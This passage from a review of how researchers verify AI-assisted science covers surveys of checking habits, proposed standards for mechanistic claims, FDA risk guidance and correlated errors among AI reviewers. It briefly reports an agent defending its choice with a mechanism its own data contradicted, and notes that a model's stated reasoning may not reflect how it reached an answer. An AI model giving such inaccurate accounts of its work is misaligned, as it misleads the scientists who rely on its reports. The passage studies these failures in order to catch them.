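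Respondents also rated their confidence in their own evaluation. Neither the kind nor the number of checks predicted this confidence. It rose with trust in the tool (a correlation of 0.33) and with confidence in doing the task without it (0.30). Respondents may be trusting the tool instead of checking its output, or their accounts may be too brief to show a link between checking and confidence, since someone who wrote "I ran it" may have done more. O'Brien and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, a researcher's confidence is poor evidence of how thoroughly they checked.

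The percentages in the table are minimums for the same reason. About 29 per cent of these respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they regularly use unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program, but only 3 per cent mentioned automated tests in their accounts.

### Researchers thinking aloud

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports what 15 researchers, eleven of them doctoral students, said while they worked. In remote sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, the participants explored a research topic with an AI tool of their choice, then with Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citations, and Elicit, which uses language models to summarise papers.

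All 15 participants relied on signs of credibility, such as a familiar author's name. Such signs are a reason to trust a paper, but they are little evidence that the AI tool summarised it correctly. Eight repeatedly checked names, dates and citations by hand. Those checks can still miss a citation to a real paper that has nothing to do with the point it is supposed to support, a problem one participant described. Another tried to build trust by asking a tool for its reasoning. That check uses nothing outside the conversation, and the tool's written reasoning may not describe how it got its answer.

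Seven participants complained that the tools' answers were all worded with equal confidence, which didn't help them decide what to check. Ten participants dealt with this by using AI only for tasks where a mistake would do little harm.

Neither study shows whether the checks were adequate. O'Brien and colleagues had the respondents' descriptions but not their code, and Gautam and colleagues recorded how participants judged the tools' output but did not count the errors they missed. To find out, researchers could plant known errors in some AI-written analyses, leave others correct, and count how often each kind of check caught an error or flagged a correct analysis.

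Practice has also changed since 2025. Most of the survey's respondents weren't using agents that run and repair their own code. Such agents can also write their own tests, so scientists may increasingly judge an agent's checks instead of devising their own.

### Standards for claims about mechanisms

Several recent proposals for what people should check differ in what they apply to. McCormick's applies to individual claims. He wants every explanation of a mechanism to come with a "mechanism card", a short appendix stating what the authors assume about the mechanism, what they assume about how their measurements relate to it, and which questions those assumptions are enough to answer. The card must also name at least one falsifier, an experiment or measurement that could rule the mechanism out.

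If several mechanisms remain possible, the authors should report them all and say which conclusions hold under every one. A list of possible causes isn't enough. A language model asked why a compound dissolves badly might list tight molecular packing, a high melting point and weak attraction to water. A high melting point is often a sign of tight packing, while weak attraction to water is a rival explanation. The list doesn't show which causes are rivals, so a chemist reading it wouldn't know what to test next.

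McCormick is inconsistent about how much of this he would require. In his introduction he asks for at least one of three things: a statement of assumptions, a test that distinguishes the rival mechanisms, or a report of the mechanisms that remain. Later he asks for a card with every mechanistic explanation and a discriminating test of every mechanistic claim. Under the weaker version, authors could comply by listing their assumptions without testing any of them.

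Eulig judges the AI system, and would score it separately on three things:

- task outcome, or whether it got the right result;
- mechanism fidelity, or whether its explanation is correct wherever it claims the explanation holds;
- epistemic honesty, or whether it admits limits and changes its mind when its data contradict it.

A system earns the trust people give a co-author if it reaches the threshold on all three, and otherwise remains a tool. Separate scores make sense because an average would have hidden a failure in the particle-detector experiment. The agent rejected a false hint based on the evidence, but then defended its own choice with a mechanism its data contradicted.

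Eulig leaves the thresholds to each field, which would also have to decide how many runs to require. An agent that gives a wrong mechanism 45 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of making no such error in five runs, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. To rule out a 5 per cent error rate with the same confidence, testers would need 59 runs without an error. No prompt in the detector experiment had more than five runs with the same model, and Eulig doesn't claim to have measured how common the failure is.

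Eulig accepts that scoring the outcome alone is enough for some purposes. A classifier doesn't need a correct mechanism if it will only see the kind of data it was tested on. The stricter standard is for claims that people will apply beyond the tested conditions.

### Whether a check addressed the claim

A sound check can still address the wrong claim, as when Lean accepts a proof of a slightly different theorem. In November 2026, Eigner and colleagues proposed a framework for catching this in any field. They distinguish the claim (what the author says), the artefact (what the software runs) and the verdict (what the software reports). A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it can't show that the artefact matches the claim.

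Under the framework, the researcher fixes the list of claims before running any tool, so that nobody can quietly swap a hard claim for an easier one. Several tools then check each claim. The claim is translated for each tool from the original wording, so that a mistake in one translation doesn't spread to the others. The tools should also use different methods, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or numerical approximation, in the hope that they will fail in different cases.

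An auditor, which may be an AI system, turns each artefact back into an ordinary sentence and compares it with the claim. The auditor also changes one assumption or piece of data at a time and runs the check again. If the check still passes when the change should have made it fail, the check didn't depend on what was changed. Each claim then gets one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
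| Faithful | The audit found no difference between the checks and the claim |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else |
| Undecided | Nobody can establish whether the two match |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed |

A person makes the decisions at four points. Before the run, they state the claims and what they will accept as success. After the tools finish, they review how the software interpreted any ambiguous wording. They then decide what to do about each mismatch the auditor found, and finally accept or reject the verdicts.

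As Eigner and colleagues acknowledge, if two statistics packages both show that one group scored higher than another, the arithmetic is probably right for that data and plan of analysis, but the plan may still be wrong. Their framework also excludes empirical claims that need testing against new data. The team has run only the tool stage, on two small mathematical claims, so nobody knows how many mismatches the audit would find or how long it would take.

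### Whether people can defend the result

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume for the sake of argument that AI systems outperform people at the core tasks of science. They argue that scientists should still be able to explain, defend and contest what they publish, because a society without that ability can't notice or correct its own mistakes.

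Heidari and Mohseni would test researchers' understanding where universities and journals already test it, in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers. They don't rely on rules about forming an opinion before asking an AI tool, because nobody can see whether a researcher did so. Whether researchers can defend their work without AI matters more than whether they used it. A named person should also be responsible for each research question and conclusion.

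Under such standards, a finding would count as verified if somebody has checked it by methods the field accepts, such as replication or formal proof. It would count as understood only if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Many of the theorems OpenAI released in October 2026 are verified but not understood, because they have Lean proofs that nobody has yet absorbed. Papers would have to label such findings and say when an argument depends on one. Funders would pay people to explain them, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm or on which many other findings depend.

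The weakness of this standard is that people can fluently defend a false mechanism. A chemist could get through a job talk by explaining that compounds dissolve because they have enough oxygen and nitrogen, and nineteenth-century doctors could defend the theory of bad air. Audience questions help, since somebody may ask about uric acid, which is rich in oxygen and nitrogen but barely dissolves in water. But if nobody asks, the field could label a correct result as understood based on a wrong explanation, so it would also need tests like McCormick's.

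### Two older approaches

The REFORMS checklist, which Sayash Kapoor and 18 other researchers published in 2024, covers studies that use machine learning to make scientific claims. Researchers who use it answer 32 questions, including which population their claim is about, whether they kept training and test data apart, and where they don't expect their findings to hold. Honest answers would have exposed many of the cases of leakage described earlier. The drug company's chemists would also have had to say that they had tested their model only on familiar compounds.

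REFORMS is a reporting standard with no pass mark, and it doesn't require researchers to distinguish between rival mechanisms. A team could therefore answer all 32 questions well even if their model only counts atoms.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead bases the evidence a model needs on what people will use it for. The agency set this out for AI in draft guidance in January 2025, after issuing similar final guidance in 2023 for computer simulations of medical devices. The AI draft covers models that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk based on how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

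In one of the draft's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital. Both factors are high, so strong evidence is needed to support using the model. In another, a model checks how full the vials of an injected drug are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials independently. The model has less influence, so its mistakes are less likely to reach a patient.

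The draft leaves out the use of AI in drug discovery, where many of the disputes about mechanisms arise. Its reasoning still applies there, because chemists' decisions also vary in how easy they are to reverse.

### One claim under six standards

Suppose the drug company's agent reports that a new compound blocks an enzyme by binding at site B, a pocket some distance from the active site, where the enzyme does its chemistry. The agent's evidence is that the compound slows the enzyme by 90 per cent in repeated test-tube experiments, and that a co-folding model places the compound in site B with high confidence.

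The compound slows the enzyme, but the evidence that it binds at site B is weak. Co-folding models often kept a ligand in its usual place after researchers had destroyed the binding pocket, even when the models' confidence scores were high. The compound might instead bind in the active site, or its molecules might clump together and trap the enzyme, a well-known cause of false positives in drug screening.

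The chemists then run three more experiments. In the first, they add a little detergent, which breaks up clumps. In the second, they add much more of the substance the enzyme normally acts on, which should push out anything competing for the active site. The compound still works in both. In the third, they change one amino acid in site B. The altered enzyme behaves normally on its own, but the compound now slows it by only 10 per cent. Nobody can yet explain how a compound in site B stops a reaction at the active site.

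| Standard | With the first two pieces of evidence | After the three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| McCormick | Site B is one of several possible mechanisms | Site B is established, given a stated assumption about the altered enzyme |
| Eulig | Right result, untested mechanism | The mechanism has survived a test, but one claim can't earn the agent co-author trust |
| Eigner and colleagues | Statement changed, because the software shows only where a model predicts binding | The audit can check the analysis, but the laboratory evidence is outside its scope |
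| Heidari and Mohseni | The slowing is verified and the site is not | The site is verified, but how it stops the enzyme is not understood |
| REFORMS | Satisfied if the team reports the model and its data fully | The same |
| The FDA's reasoning | Enough for choosing which compounds to make next | Stronger, but possibly still too little for a decision about patients |

The assumption in McCormick's row is that changing the amino acid affected only site B. If the change also altered the enzyme's shape elsewhere, the compound might have stopped binding there instead. The card would have to include this assumption, and could include a result that would disprove it, such as an X-ray structure that shows the compound in another pocket.

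Eulig's verdict also depends on how much the agent claims. If the agent also claims that the compound will block related enzymes in the same way, someone has to test one of those enzymes. The agent would lose marks for honesty if it saw signs of clumping in its data and left them out of the report.

The FDA's reasoning is the most permissive in the middle column, but it doesn't really conflict with McCormick's. He objects to publishing a hunch about site B as a discovery, but not to using it to choose the next twenty compounds. The risk for the chemists is that someone will mistake the hunch for a discovery, for example if a colleague finds "binds at site B" in a database two years later and designs a drug around it.

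The last column differs because McCormick is asking here where the compound binds, which the experiments answer, while Heidari and Mohseni also want someone to be able to say why binding there works. Knowing where the compound binds is enough for a company that only needs to know which part of the molecule to leave alone, but a company that wants to predict which mutations will make patients resistant to the drug will probably also need some of the explanation for why it works.

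### What stricter standards cost

Patients may need a treatment before researchers can explain how it works. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their standard still allows people to use a finding that is verified but not understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. In an emergency, researchers could even skip the work of understanding during the research, provided the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agree through a democratic process, the researchers disclose it, and somebody explains the results later. A democratic process could be slow in an emergency, so governments would have to settle the procedure beforehand. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones.

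Checks also take expert time. Eulig's regime-shift check took almost no extra work because the data already existed, and running the simulator again would have taken little effort. Making and testing an altered enzyme might take a biochemist several weeks. The FDA's approach handles this best of the six because it puts the effort where a mistake would do the most harm. Eigner and colleagues also suggest saving time by sending people the claims that are ambiguously worded, that tools disagree on, or that have serious mismatches, and giving less attention to those that several different tools have proved. They admit that a claim every tool misread in the same way would appear to have no problems and be reviewed last.

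Human work would often fail these standards too. In this survey, only about a third of respondents said they regularly used code review, and many papers written without AI propose a mechanism without testing its rivals. Applying the standards only to AI-assisted papers would be unfair and would distort comparisons with other papers. But a standard can be sound even if people often fail it, and McCormick's discriminating experiments are worth doing whether a person or an AI proposed the mechanism.

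The requirement to understand the work is more open to this objection, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistics software does. Heidari and Mohseni answer that somebody else usually understands the software, but perhaps nobody understands an AI-generated result. Koskinen drew much the same distinction for instruments. It is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but only for results that no specialist has worked through.

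### When AI systems check one another

AI systems could save expert time by doing the checking. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the systems that produced the results.

Suppose three AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only about 1 false claim in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from misreadings that all three share, they will all miss about 80 in 1,000, and adding a fourth reviewer that makes the same misreadings will hardly change the number.

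Ordinary software has this problem too. In an experiment published in 1986, which Eigner and colleagues cite, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran them on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than independent errors would explain. Language models may well have more in common than those programmers did, since developers train them on much of the same text.

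Eigner and colleagues don't count agreement between AI systems as evidence that a check addressed the right claim. In their implementation, one AI system writes the code for every tool, the translations back into ordinary language and the audit, so it could make the same misreading at each stage. They recommend repeating a sample of audits with a different model or a human reviewer, and building sets of claims for which people already know the correct verdict. Researchers could use these sets to measure how often checkers fail on the same claims, which they would need to know before relying on a panel of them.

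Eulig raises a related problem with AI reviewers and debates between agents. Both rely on an agent's stated reasoning, so a coherent argument can succeed even if it is wrong. Eulig expects them to help most when combined with a check against the real world or a trusted simulation. Three AI reviewers might all find the report about site B convincing because they learned from the same published structures as the co-folding model. The result of the test on the altered enzyme would not depend on what the reviewers had learned.
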